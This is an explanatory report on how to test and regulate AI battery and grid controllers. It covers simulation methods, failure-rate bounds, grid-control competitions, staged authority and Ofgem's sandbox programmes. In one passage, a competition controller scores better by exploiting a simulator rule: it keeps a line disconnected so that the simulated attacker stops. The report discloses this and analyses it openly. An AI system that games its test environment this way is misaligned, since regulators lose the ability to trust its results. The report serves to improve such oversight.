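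The instructors' grades were fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by software, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59. They agreed about as well on the software as on the trainees. If the retest used the same three exercises, it is weaker evidence than the first exam, because the developers had already read detailed comments on those exercises.

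### Five ways to test a controller

| Method | How it works | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | The controller receives recorded inputs, and engineers examine its choices | Bad decisions in situations that have already occurred | What would have happened next if the controller had acted |
| Closed-loop simulation | The controller's actions change the simulated grid, which supplies its next inputs | Consequences that build up over time, such as oscillation | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
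| Test with real control hardware | The actual control equipment exchanges signals with a simulator | Delays, wiring faults and overloaded processors | Results from millions of scenarios, because real equipment cannot run faster than real time |
| Digital twin | The simulator stays up to date with data from the real system | Likely behaviour under current conditions | Behaviour in conditions where nobody has checked the twin |
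| Shadow running | The controller works on live data, and staff record its outputs without carrying them out | Performance with real delays, gaps and errors in the data | The effects of its actions, or its response to events that did not occur during the trial |

Replaying recorded data costs little, but it can make a bad controller look good. Suppose the frequency in a recording falls to 49.5 hertz and recovers a minute later because other plants responded. If the controller wrongly orders the batteries to charge, the recorded frequency still recovers. In a closed-loop simulation, the extra demand would make the frequency fall further, and the controller would have to respond to that lower frequency.

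Hardware tests find problems that software tests miss. If a meter averages its readings over one second and messages take two seconds to arrive, the controller acts on data about three seconds old. With frequency falling by 0.17 hertz per second, as in the earlier emergency, its reading would be about 0.5 hertz too high. The controller might receive a reading of 49.9 hertz and do very little when the real frequency was 49.4.

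Several organisations are building facilities that combine these methods. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) describes ARIES, a platform at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States that could connect AI in a virtual environment to physical equipment and real-world data. Kroposki presents this as a research opportunity rather than a completed test. An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), lists model validation and certification among the unsolved problems.

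A digital twin needs its own evidence before anyone relies on it. The NATS exams ran on a twin of British airspace built by Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) divide the argument that the twin is good enough for its intended uses into smaller claims, and list the evidence, assumptions and thresholds that each one needs. They do not yet claim that the twin meets all these requirements.

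Whether a twin is accurate enough depends on its intended uses. Bluebird's twin models high-altitude airspace in detail but simplifies the busier airspace around London's airports, so it could be good enough for training software in high-altitude airspace but not around London. A regulator should also expect stronger evidence when a company uses a twin to justify live operation than when it uses one for research.

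Bluebird's developers also plan a live shadow trial covering one sector of airspace, and are still building the connection to live data. Shadow running is a sensible last step before a system acts, but it tests the system only on events that occur during the trial. In six months, the battery controller might encounter only a handful of serious grid disturbances.

### How many clean trials are enough

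A controller that passes all n independent trials might still have a true failure rate, p, above zero, because a rare fault may not have shown up. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong decisions this would still permit |
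|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About 216 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | About 8 a year |
| 24 million | 1 in 8 million | About 1 a year |

The last column uses the controller's 21,600 decisions a day. Even if a company reports 30,000 tests without a failure, the result is still compatible with the error rate of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier audit example. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 tests to support the same figure.

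Computing power is not the main obstacle. If each trial covers one minute of grid operation, 24 million trials cover 400,000 hours. Bluebird's twin can simulate one sector of airspace at about 50 times real speed, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). At that speed, a grid simulator would need 8,000 hours on one computer, or 80 hours on a hundred. Real control hardware runs at normal speed, so the same trials using it would take about 46 years on one test rig.

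Independence is much harder to achieve. The controller's inputs barely change in 4 seconds, so if it makes a good decision now, the next one will probably be good too. A simulated day contains 21,600 decisions but far fewer separate tests. The same is true when engineers create many variations of a few recorded days. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

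where m is the number of trials based on each recorded day and r is the correlation between their results. If the company makes 300 variations of each of 100 days, it has 30,000 trials. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 970 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 320, which would permit 67 wrong decisions a day.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose the grid is in a serious emergency for about five minutes a year, which affects about one decision in 100,000. A random sample of 30,000 decisions has a 26% chance of including any from an emergency. If engineers instead run 3,000 independent trials in emergency conditions and find no wrong decisions, the bound for those conditions is 1 in 1,000. Since the controller makes only about 79 emergency decisions a year, the bound allows about one wrong emergency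 decision every 13 years. Testing selected emergencies is therefore far more informative about them than random testing, provided the engineers have thought of the right ones.

Operating limits make the remaining errors less serious. If each instruction is capped at 4 MW, a wrong decision on a normal day has little effect, even if there are two a day. The tests can then concentrate on a fault that causes 30 wrong instructions in a row, and on whether the automatic stop detects it.

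A formal check can prove that the device enforcing those limits follows a rule in every case, not just in a sample of cases. Suppose the device reads frequency from 49 to 51 hertz in steps of 0.01, and the controller can request any change from −800 MW to 800 MW in steps of 1 MW. A computer can check all 201 × 1,601 combinations, or about 322,000, in seconds. The proof assumes that the frequency reading is correct, so the company still has to test the meters. Engineers can also prove some properties of small neural networks, but the calculations become much harder as networks grow.

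### Learning controllers on simulated grids

Most public evidence about machine-learning controllers for transmission grids comes from a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, launched them with partners in 2019. Entrants' software has to keep a simulated grid running by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations and changing the output of power stations. Many entrants use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a score.

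*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compares several approaches on a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. A full run covers four weeks in 8,064 five-minute steps.

| Controller | Average share of the four weeks survived |
|---|---|
| Takes no action | 10.5% |
| Basic learned controller (DQN) | 1.1% |
| Learned controller that changes power station output | 20.7% |
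| Learned controller that rearranges the network | 40.3% |
| Improved version with added rules (Rainbow PPO) | 91.8% |
| Search through possible future actions, based on the game-playing program AlphaZero | 98.4% |

Without the "no action" baseline, a reader might not realise that the basic learned controller did worse than no controller. The best result, 98.4%, is impressive for research but would not be acceptable in a control room. If failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3% of the four-week runs would end in a blackout. The figures for the two best methods also average the peak result from each of four training runs, so a version chosen in advance might do worse.

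The most recent results come from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's *AI Competitions* announced a competition in each field for 2026. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries in the power grid competition. The entry had to run a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines for a week while a simulated attacker disconnected lines without warning.

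This controller uses optimisation and approximate calculations to shortlist actions, simulates each for the next ten minutes and picks the best. It has no learned decision rule. In the developers' own tests it completed 706 of 764 scenarios, compared with 152 for taking no action. An existing optimiser used alone completed only 70, mostly because its actions required changes that power stations could not make. On the competition's hidden final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

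The 19 failures in the final test give a failure rate of 9%, with a 95% range of about 6% to 14%. This rate allows a fair comparison between controllers that face the same attacks, but it does not estimate how often a real grid would fail, because the competition schedules about 16 attacks a week across three regions.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components, with little success. A model that suggested extra actions made no detectable difference, and the best model for ranking actions only matched the hand-written ranking. A model that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. Zetto and colleagues similarly suggest that much of the skill in grid control may come from search and physical rules rather than reinforcement learning. Better learned controllers may still be possible, but given these results, a company proposing one should compare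 it with a good conventional controller.

Learned controllers can also fail quickly in unfamiliar conditions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) trained one on the 14-substation grid and tested it in runs of up to 200 steps. It lasted 164 steps on average under normal conditions, but fewer than 50 when Malik disconnected a line. A version that planned at two levels and filtered out unsafe actions consistently reached the end of the run. That is a large improvement, but Malik ran only 20 of these stress tests, and 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

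*FLARE* tested its language models on altered network layouts, shares of local generation and levels of demand, and found no consistent change in the quality of their decisions. It cautions that this does not prove they can handle other changes. The AI4REALNET project uses software "perturbation agents" to look for weaknesses more systematically. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) expresses performance under each kind of disturbance as a percentage of normal performance and maps where on the grid disturbances do the most harm. The project's wider test plan has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, including simulated cyber attacks and equipment failures, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

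System operators are helping to make such tests more realistic. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents 39 standard tasks created with RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and NESO's predecessor. Common learning methods struggled with these tasks but did much better when combined with simple rules based on operators' practice. Marchesini and colleagues say that simulators need to become more realistic before anyone can deploy these methods.

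All these grid benchmarks test slower decisions than the battery controller makes. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) classifies the competition work as steady-state control, meaning that the simulator calculates power flows after the grid has settled and does not represent the first few seconds after a power station fails. Success in the competitions therefore does not show that a controller would respond well to a sudden fall in frequency.

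### How simulation misleads

A simulator can leave out physics that matters on the real grid. One common approximation speeds up power-flow calculations by ignoring changes in voltage. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, excessive voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another. A simulator using that approximation would not show the voltage rising, so a controller that made it worse could still pass. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use the approximation only to shortlist actions, then check them with a fuller calculation.

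Some researchers now replace the physical calculations with trained models, which are faster but can fail on a new grid. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (2026) reports that published errors were up to 3,222 times as large on unfamiliar grids as on familiar ones. On the unfamiliar grids, two of the models were less accurate than the simple approximation they were meant to improve on. A grid's similarity to the training grids did not reliably predict how accurate a model would be, so a regulator should ask for accuracy tests on the specific grid where the model will be used.

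Testing a safety filter in the same simulator it uses for its predictions can hide errors in the physics. Malik's filter simulates the grid to predict the effect of each action, and the test uses the same software to determine what happens. If the software underestimates how much power a line carries, the filter will approve a dangerous action and the test will record a success. Judging the results with a second, independently written simulator would reduce this risk.

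A test of one company's controller can also miss its interaction with others. Suppose the grid is 500 MW short. The battery controller adds 400 MW and passes the test because it nearly fills the gap. But if the controllers at the two other companies with the same software do the same, the three add 1,200 MW and create a surplus of 700 MW. They may then all switch to charging at once and cause another shortage. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which several learning controllers share a grid. It is a start, but real interactions also involve data centres, traders and protection relays that no company's simulator fully represents.

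Developers can tune a controller to exploit the rules of a simulation. In the AI4REALNET competition, the simulated attacker stops attacking a region if one of the lines on its target list is already disconnected. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid is not too heavily loaded. This cut the number of attacks in their 764 tests from 2,378 to 62. A real attacker would choose another line, and the grid would have less spare capacity to cope because one line was already disconnected. The developers explain this openly and report that the controller completed 706 scenarios with the trick and still completed 679 without it. A company seeking approval might be less forthcoming, so the regulator should check for rules in the simulator that a controller could exploit.

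Repeated testing on the same scenarios can also inflate a system's score, even if nobody intends it to. During development, the team ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on the same 208 scenarios and kept what worked. The controller scored 72.9 on those scenarios and 64.4 on the hidden final ones, although it completed slightly more of the final ones. The developers have not identified the cause of the drop. Tuning to the development scenarios may explain part of it, or the final scenarios may have been harder.

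The competition's retraining stage also shows the danger of small samples. The team's software tested an alternative set of disconnected lines on ten scenarios and adopted it because it scored 16.5 points higher. On the 208 development scenarios, the gain was only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. In the final stage, the same alternative scored 4.2 points lower on the ten scenarios, so the software rejected it. A company that retrains its battery controller monthly might be tempted to use a similarly quick check.

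Synthetic data cause problems when nobody has compared them with real records. RTE has published a dataset covering the layout of the whole French transmission grid over three years, but the dataset omits how much power enters and leaves at each point. In September 2026, the open-source foundation LF Energy (2026) hosted the launch of a competition to reconstruct those amounts. The results could be very useful for research, but a reconstruction can obey the laws of physics and still be wrong about when French demand is high.

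The most important errors in synthetic data are in how often events coincide. Suppose very high demand and very low wind each occur in 1% of hours. If the data generator treats them as independent, they coincide for less than one hour a year. If low wind is ten times as likely as usual when demand is very high, they coincide for about nine hours a year. The synthetic data would match the real averages for demand and wind but contain far too few of the most dangerous hours. Engineers should therefore compare synthetic data with real records that the generator has never used, especially for extremes and combinations of events.

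The connection between a controller and its simulator can also go wrong. The controller from Krame Kadurha and colleagues estimates how each action will shift power between lines. In their own tests, it updated these estimates whenever the network's layout changed, but on the competition platform the same code kept using estimates for the initial layout. A regulator should not assume that software behaves the same way after a company moves it from a test computer to a control room.

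### Who should run the tests

The company should run most of the tests, because it knows the equipment and has to repeat them every month. But it also wants the system to pass, so somebody else should choose some of the scenarios and keep them hidden from the company. An independent laboratory can do this for several companies, which would share the cost of simulators and hardware. NATS used certified assessors, but it is also helping to develop the programs, so its exams were less independent than an outside laboratory's would be.

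The regulator's main tasks are to approve the claim and the pass criteria, decide which scenarios nobody may omit, and repeat enough tests to check the company's results. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues similarly has a regulatory officer assess whether AI-supported decisions meet established standards. For a fast controller, a written summary of test results is not enough to do this. To repeat a test, the regulator needs:

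- the exact version of the controller, with its limits and settings
- the same version of the simulator, and the records that the company used to check it
- the scenarios, including the random numbers that determine when simulated faults occur
- the pass criteria, with proof of when the company set them
- the result of every run, including failed and abandoned ones
- a description of the computer, because a slower one may miss the 4-second deadline.

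Open software makes this much easier. RTE's simulator is open source, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues have published their code, settings and the result for each scenario. AI4REALNET (2026) says that all the project's code is public and that the components are due to be integrated on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project is moving its tools to LF Energy so that no single organisation owns them. A regulator can learn a lot from such tools, but a company's own controller and grid data will usually be confidential.

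Some public bodies already run their own simulations. NRC staff use reactor codes such as TRACE to check plant owners' safety calculations, including how automatic safety systems respond to an accident. On the North American grid, planning coordinators such as ERCOT use simulation in their regular checks of remedial action schemes. Both examples concern conventional automation, and there is no well-known case of an energy regulator running its own simulations of a trained controller. Ofgem's planned AI sandbox could be a place to start.

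An outside body has to test several companies' systems together, because competitors will not give one another their software. The grid operator is usually the best choice, since it has the most complete model of the network and often a simulator for training staff. Manufacturers of wind, solar and battery equipment already supply some grid operators with sealed models, which engineers can run but cannot open. The three battery companies could do the same with their controllers. Each time a company retrained its controller, it would have to supply a new sealed model, and the grid operator would have to run all three models together before the company installed the update.

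## Sandboxes, supervised trials and other structured learning programmes

If the three companies' battery controllers pass a joint simulation, someone still has to decide whether they may run real batteries, how many, and what would change that decision. A regulator and firms can gather evidence for the decision through a structured learning programme, a planned series of tests, trials or discussions held before rules or permissions change. A common form is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules.

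### Turning a trial into regulatory knowledge

A company joins a trial to find out whether its product works, but the regulator needs an answer that it can also use for the next company. The regulator should therefore begin with a question whose answer would change what it does. "Does a controller respond to a real power station failure as its simulation predicted?" is more useful than "Can AI run batteries safely?", which is too broad. If the controller responds as predicted, the regulator can rely more on simulation for later applicants. If it doesn't, the regulator can demand more live testing.

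Entry criteria should keep out systems that are not ready. For the battery controller, the regulator could require that a separate device enforces the operating limits, that the fallback has passed a recent test, and that somebody on duty has the authority to end the trial.

The company and the regulator agree on what data to collect and what to measure before the trial starts. If the claim is that the batteries reach their contracted output within 10 seconds, they should test it with a separate power meter. They also need something to compare the controller with, such as the fixed rule it would replace. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a trouble-free month was due to a good controller or a calm grid.

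Some stop conditions should take effect after a single event, such as the batteries charging at high power during a shortage. Others depend on how often something happens. Suppose the simulation predicts an average of one unnecessary automatic stop a month. If that prediction is right, two stops in a month would be unremarkable, but four or more would occur in only about 2% of months. Four is therefore a reasonable point at which to pause and investigate.

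When the trial ends, somebody has to decide whether to widen, reduce or withdraw the controller's authority, or extend the trial. The company should not be able to keep repeating a trial until the controller passes. If a bad controller has a 5% chance of passing each independent attempt, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The regulator should therefore record every attempt, including any that the company abandoned.

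The published findings should be useful to people who did not take part in the trial. For example, a finding that frequency readings arrived three seconds late at two sites, when the simulator had assumed no delay, gives another battery company a specific problem to check for, whereas "the controller performed well" does not. The findings should also cover failures, conditions that never occurred during the trial, and any rule the regulator intends to change.

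### A staged route for the battery controller

The controller could gain authority in four stages. The figures are invented, but a regulator would need figures like them.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Evidence needed to move up | Grounds for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Show its proposed instructions to staff while the existing fixed rule runs the batteries | 90 days with no proposal to increase charging below 49.8 hertz, and choices that match the simulation | Unexplained differences from the simulation, which send the company back to testing |
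| Approved actions | Propose a charging plan every 15 minutes, which an engineer approves or rejects | Staff catch at least 90 of 100 deliberately bad plans and complete a manual takeover within 120 seconds | Staff start approving plans too quickly to have read them |
| Small automatic actions | Run 10 MW of batteries, with a new instruction every 4 seconds | 90 days with no increase in charging during a shortage, and an automatic stop and fallback that work in every test | One such increase, four unnecessary stops in a month, or slower intervention by staff |
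| Wider authority | Run 40 MW, then 100, 200 and 400 MW | Stop and fallback tests at each new size, and a joint simulation with other companies' latest versions | Any of the grounds above, an undeclared model change, or a grid change that shortens the time to harm |

In 90 days of advising, the controller would propose about 1.9 million instructions, few of them for emergencies. Staff could not read them all, so software would select for review those that differ most from the fixed rule. If frequency fell below 49.8 hertz 20 times in that period, the company would need almost four years to collect 300 such events without a failure, enough to support a claim that the controller fails in fewer than 1% of them. Live advice therefore cannot replace simulation, but the company can use it to check whether the simulation predicted what the controller would do in those 20 events.

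A more awkward weakness of the second stage is that it would provide little evidence about how the model behaves over 4 seconds. An engineer can judge 96 plans a day but not 21,600 instructions, so the fixed rule would still make the second-by-second adjustments within each approved plan. The stage would, however, teach staff how the model plans and where it goes wrong. The company should spread the 100 bad plans over several months, because staff who expect one in the next hour will check more carefully than usual. If staff really catch only 80% of bad plans, they have less than a 1% chance of catching 90 or more in the test.

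The starting size of 10 MW is based on the time to harm. If 10 MW of batteries switch from discharging to charging in the earlier emergency, the grid loses 20 MW. Frequency then takes about 168 seconds to fall to the level at which relays disconnect customers, which is longer than the 120 seconds the engineer needs. At most 14 MW of batteries could switch and still leave the engineer 120 seconds. A 40 MW site would leave 42 seconds, and the full 400 MW would leave about 4.

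Above 14 MW, the company cannot rely on a person to prevent the worst case, so the evidence has to come from tests of the automatic stop. If all three companies using the same software ran 10 MW trials at once, a shared fault could remove 60 MW and cut the time to harm to 56 seconds. The regulator could avoid this by staggering the trials or giving each company a smaller share.

Monthly retraining would produce three new versions during each 90-day stage. The company should keep one version throughout each of the first three stages so that the evidence from each stage concerns a single model. Once the controller has wider authority, each new version could run for a week in shadow mode alongside the current one, then control 10 MW for another week before it takes over the rest. This two-week delay would matter little unless grid conditions were changing very quickly.

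Increasing the controller's authority should require the agreement of the regulator, or of the grid operator if the regulator delegates the decision. An engineer on duty should be able to reduce that authority immediately, without anyone's agreement, and switch to the fallback.

California regulates driverless cars in stages, requiring companies to get separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer a service to the public. In August 2023, state regulators allowed the company Cruise to expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, and it agreed.

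On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later but left its permit to test with a safety driver in place. Because it issued permits in stages, the department could move the company back without ending its programme. However, the earlier stages had not revealed this fault, and the department said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report on the crash to a federal safety agency. A regulator running a staged trial therefore needs direct access to the vehicle's recordings.

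### Ofgem's four programmes

Ofgem has three programmes for AI and innovation under way or in preparation, and has proposed a fourth. They suit different questions, as the table shows for the battery company.

| Programme | What happens | A question it could answer about the battery controller |
|---|---|---|
| AI Reg Lab | Licence holders and their partners discuss real or hypothetical uses of AI in relation to Ofgem's guidance and rules | Does a retrained model count as a new system? |
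| AI technical sandbox | Companies test AI in an environment separate from live systems | What does the controller do when a simulated power station fails? |
| Energy Regulation Sandbox | Companies run live trials with some rules relaxed | Does a 10 MW trial work on the real grid, if an existing rule would otherwise prevent it? |
| Future Regulation Sandbox (proposed) | Ofgem and companies try out a possible rule change before Ofgem adopts it | Can companies declare a time to harm that Ofgem is able to check? |

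The Reg Lab has published the most so far. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026) presents its findings as participants' views, not Ofgem's policy. Ofgem's later *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) favours "a human-led, AI-assisted decision environment" with good data, clear explanations and proper governance. That aim is sensible for a tool that advises planners or control-room staff, but it offers little help with a controller that acts every 4 seconds, where people lead mainly by setting the limits beforehand.

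Ofgem is considering the themes from both sets of findings in its regular review of how it regulates AI. Discussion is an inexpensive way to learn where companies find a rule unclear, but it cannot establish whether a controller works, so Ofgem should not treat agreement in the Reg Lab as technical evidence.

The technical sandbox should produce such evidence. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), published on 3 June, reports 32 responses and strong support for the sandbox. Ofgem decided to run a 12-month pilot, with one or more rounds of testing for a limited number of uses. Participants must document their methods, results and risks, and Ofgem will publish combined findings that leave out confidential material.

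Taking part is not approval and does not guarantee a place in another programme. Ofgem says the results will inform later decisions without determining them. This protects Ofgem from appearing to certify a product it has seen only in artificial conditions. It also means the battery company could complete every test and still not know what evidence would let it go live. Respondents asked for clearer routes from testing to deployment. Ofgem answered that each project should consider from the start which licences, industry codes or market rules might have to change.

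Ofgem planned to start its sandbox pilot and open applications in late autumn 2026, and to run the first tests from early 2027, if participation guidance, governance and staff were ready. It expects to publish lessons from the pilot by the end of 2027. Ofgem is already consulting on good practice guidance for AI assurance, which it may have to revise once the sandbox has produced results.

Only licence holders, market participants and operators of essential services can lead a project. Some respondents wanted start-ups and technology suppliers to lead projects too, but Ofgem decided that they may join only as partners. The restriction is reasonable for a first pilot because Ofgem can hold a regulated company to account more easily. But the battery software's supplier, which may know the most about the model, can take part only if a customer sponsors it.

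Ofgem will choose projects partly for their relevance, regulatory uncertainty, testability, data and potential benefit to consumers. It will allow real, anonymised or synthetic data. The battery controller would also need a closed-loop simulator that represents each second after a fault. Ofgem has promised infrastructure suited to each project, so it could provide one, though a simulator is harder to provide than a dataset.

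Respondents wanted Ofgem to test AI within a complete working process, including its effects on staff and other systems. Ofgem has agreed to do this as far as is possible in a separate environment. For example, a company could bring its control-room engineers into the sandbox and measure how long they take to notice a fault.

Live trials belong in the Energy Regulation Sandbox, which grew out of a scheme that Ofgem opened in 2017. In a 2018 review of that scheme, Ofgem reported that many innovators needed advice about the rules more than exemptions from them. The battery company could be in a similar position. If no rule forbids its controller, it needs no exemption and could connect all 400 MW without entering any sandbox. The staged route would be compulsory only if NESO put it in its contracts, or if Ofgem and the industry put it in a licence or a technical code.

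### *The Grid We Need Now* and the government's plans

Ofgem's pilot is small compared with the changes that Lucy Yu proposed in *The Grid We Need Now* (September 2026), her independent review of AI in the electricity networks. The UK government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025) set the terms for her review and mentioned autonomous grids as one radical possibility. For her review, Yu gathered more than 80 survey responses, held four roundtables and interviewed over 40 experts.

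The government's page for the review, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), groups the recommendations into four areas. One is "establishing clear governance for increasing autonomy". The others are moving to AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning, making sure consumers benefit from flexible electricity use, and deploying proven AI faster.

According to Xinhua, the review recommends using continuing assessments of the likelihood and severity of disruptions to guide grid operation by 2035 and grid planning by 2036. It also recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network. Yu wrote that much of the work should start immediately but the country should prepare for "a decade of delivery".

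Risk-based operation would change the conditions in which automated systems work. Operators now prepare mostly for fixed worst cases, such as losing any one important line. Suppose protecting against the loss of one line costs £5,000 an hour, and losing it without protection would cost £50 million. In calm weather, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure each hour, the expected loss is £500 an hour, so the protection costs more than it saves. In a storm, with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected loss is £50,000 an hour, so the protection is well worth buying.

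This approach could save a great deal of money, but it depends on accurate probability estimates. If the true chance in calm weather were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be £10,000 an hour, and removing the protection would be a mistake. A trained model could then weaken the grid's defences even though it only estimates probabilities and does not control any equipment.

A regulator can test such estimates by pooling similar cases. If each of 100 similar lines had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, about nine failures would occur over a year of calm weather, compared with about 175 if the chance were 1 in 5,000. The regulator could therefore detect an error of that size without waiting for a blackout. Estimates for failures that share a cause, such as a storm that damages many lines at once, would be much harder to check. The proposed national centre could collect these records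 and keep a shared simulator and hidden test scenarios.

The government published its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) on the same day as the review. It includes a deliberately ambitious scenario in which AI agents run much of the grid. In one example, a battery decides when to charge based on local network conditions, prices and frequency, and coordinates with its neighbours to avoid overloading a substation. People set the goals and limits and monitor the results.

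According to the document, a control-room operator in this scenario could remain formally responsible for a system that processes thousands of variables a second without being able to examine its decisions. The government therefore lists staged deployment, shadow running and a gradual transfer of responsibility as key considerations, and wants systems to be able to return to less autonomous modes. It also warns that frequent software updates make it harder to test a system once and then deploy it, because a routine update could subtly change how batteries across a region behave.

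These points support a staged route, but the government has not yet said what evidence each stage should require. It asked industry "how do we stage autonomy safely?", with answers due by 6 November 2026. In *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*, Martin McCluskey (2026), the minister responsible for AI in energy, called Yu's recommendations "exciting stuff" but said that Britain must not add vulnerabilities to its energy system through technology it has not fully explored. His department will give its main response in an AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which he expects to publish in 2027.

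### Programmes in other sectors and countries

Britain's nuclear regulators have already tried something similar to the Reg Lab. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency ran a pilot AI sandbox with industry and academic experts and published the outcome in November 2023. The group considered two possible uses, one involving the condition of plant structures and the other involving robots for decommissioning. They discussed what a company would have to show in a safety case, but did not use either system at a nuclear site.

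This is a sound way to start in a high-hazard industry, because the regulators could find gaps in their own expertise before a company asked for permission. But a discussion doesn't measure how often a system fails, and neither of the two uses resembles a controller that balances a grid every few seconds.

The Financial Conduct Authority's Supercharged Sandbox, announced in 2025 with the chip company Nvidia, gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. A separate programme, AI Live Testing, helps firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The first Live Testing group, named in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and its projects concerned services such as financial guidance and complaints.

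Separate programmes for experiments and live use resemble the later stages of the battery route, but the risks differ. A bank can begin with a few hundred customers, check the answers they received and compensate anyone it misled. Everyone on a grid shares one frequency, so a battery trial can affect people who never agreed to take part. For fast trading, the FCA relies mainly on its binding rules for algorithms, which apply to every firm whether or not it joins a sandbox.

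The British government also plans an AI Growth Lab, covering the whole economy, where firms could test AI in real conditions while specific rules were temporarily changed. Ofgem notes that the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included legislation to create the lab. The government's original proposal, in October 2025, said that a breach of the terms or an unacceptable risk would stop a test and could lead to a fine. The lab could help if an energy project also needed relief from rules that Ofgem does not control. For the battery controller, the law would need to keep the grid operator's power to refuse or stop a trial.

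The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states, but companies can choose whether to take part. The Digital Omnibus postponed the original deadline of 2 August 2026 by a year.

The Act gives participants more than Ofgem's pilot does. The authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that it complies with the Act and which other authorities must take into account. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage it causes to others. The authority can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that cannot be reduced effectively.

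The Act also allows some high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, to be tested in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. These tests normally last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. One condition is that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The battery controller could meet this condition while it only gave advice. It could probably also meet it at 10 MW, because staff could correct an error before it caused a blackout. It could not meet it at 400 MW in a weak grid. Reversibility therefore works well as a limit on the early stages, but a controller that needs to act faster than people can would eventually have to leave the trial regime and satisfy the ordinary rules.

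### Do sandboxes improve rules or safety?

Most of the measured benefits of sandboxes are commercial. In the first two rounds of the FCA's original sandbox, which opened in 2016, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50 and 41 carried out tests. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch. In a 2020 study, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms entering the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable firms that did not enter.

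The comparison group makes this good evidence that sandboxes help young companies find investors. It does not show that their products were safer or that the FCA wrote better rules. Investors may have taken acceptance into the sandbox as a sign of quality, which would raise funding even if nobody learned anything from the tests. There is no comparable study of whether sandbox participants have fewer failures in infrastructure control systems than other companies.

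An American experiment that was not called a sandbox provides better evidence that trials can improve rules. For decades, the SEC restricted short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares, when a stock's price was falling. In 2005 it suspended the restriction for about 1,000 stocks, taking every third one from a list ranked by trading volume. It kept the restriction for the rest, so researchers had two similar groups to compare. They found little sign that the restriction was useful, and the SEC abolished it in 2007.

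Even a well-designed trial only tests the conditions that occur during it. Markets were fairly calm during the experiment. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the SEC introduced a narrower restriction that applies once a share has fallen 10% in a day. A trial of the battery controller in a mild summer could mislead Ofgem in the same way.

The battery company could still make this kind of comparison during the 10 MW stage by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether the new controller or the old fixed rule runs the batteries. After 90 days, each would have run for about 45, in similar weather and market conditions. The results would help compare the two on cost, accuracy and battery wear, but not on how they handle rare emergencies.

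Critics have good reason to distrust trials with selected participants, because companies that volunteer are often better prepared than those that do not. Ofgem's preference for projects with suitable data and clear tests may strengthen that tendency. If five of fifty battery companies took part and all five did well, Ofgem would know little about the other forty-five. It should therefore use the sandbox to learn how systems fail and which measurements reveal those failures, and then require every company to run the relevant tests. It could also seek out one or two companies with old equipment or poor data.

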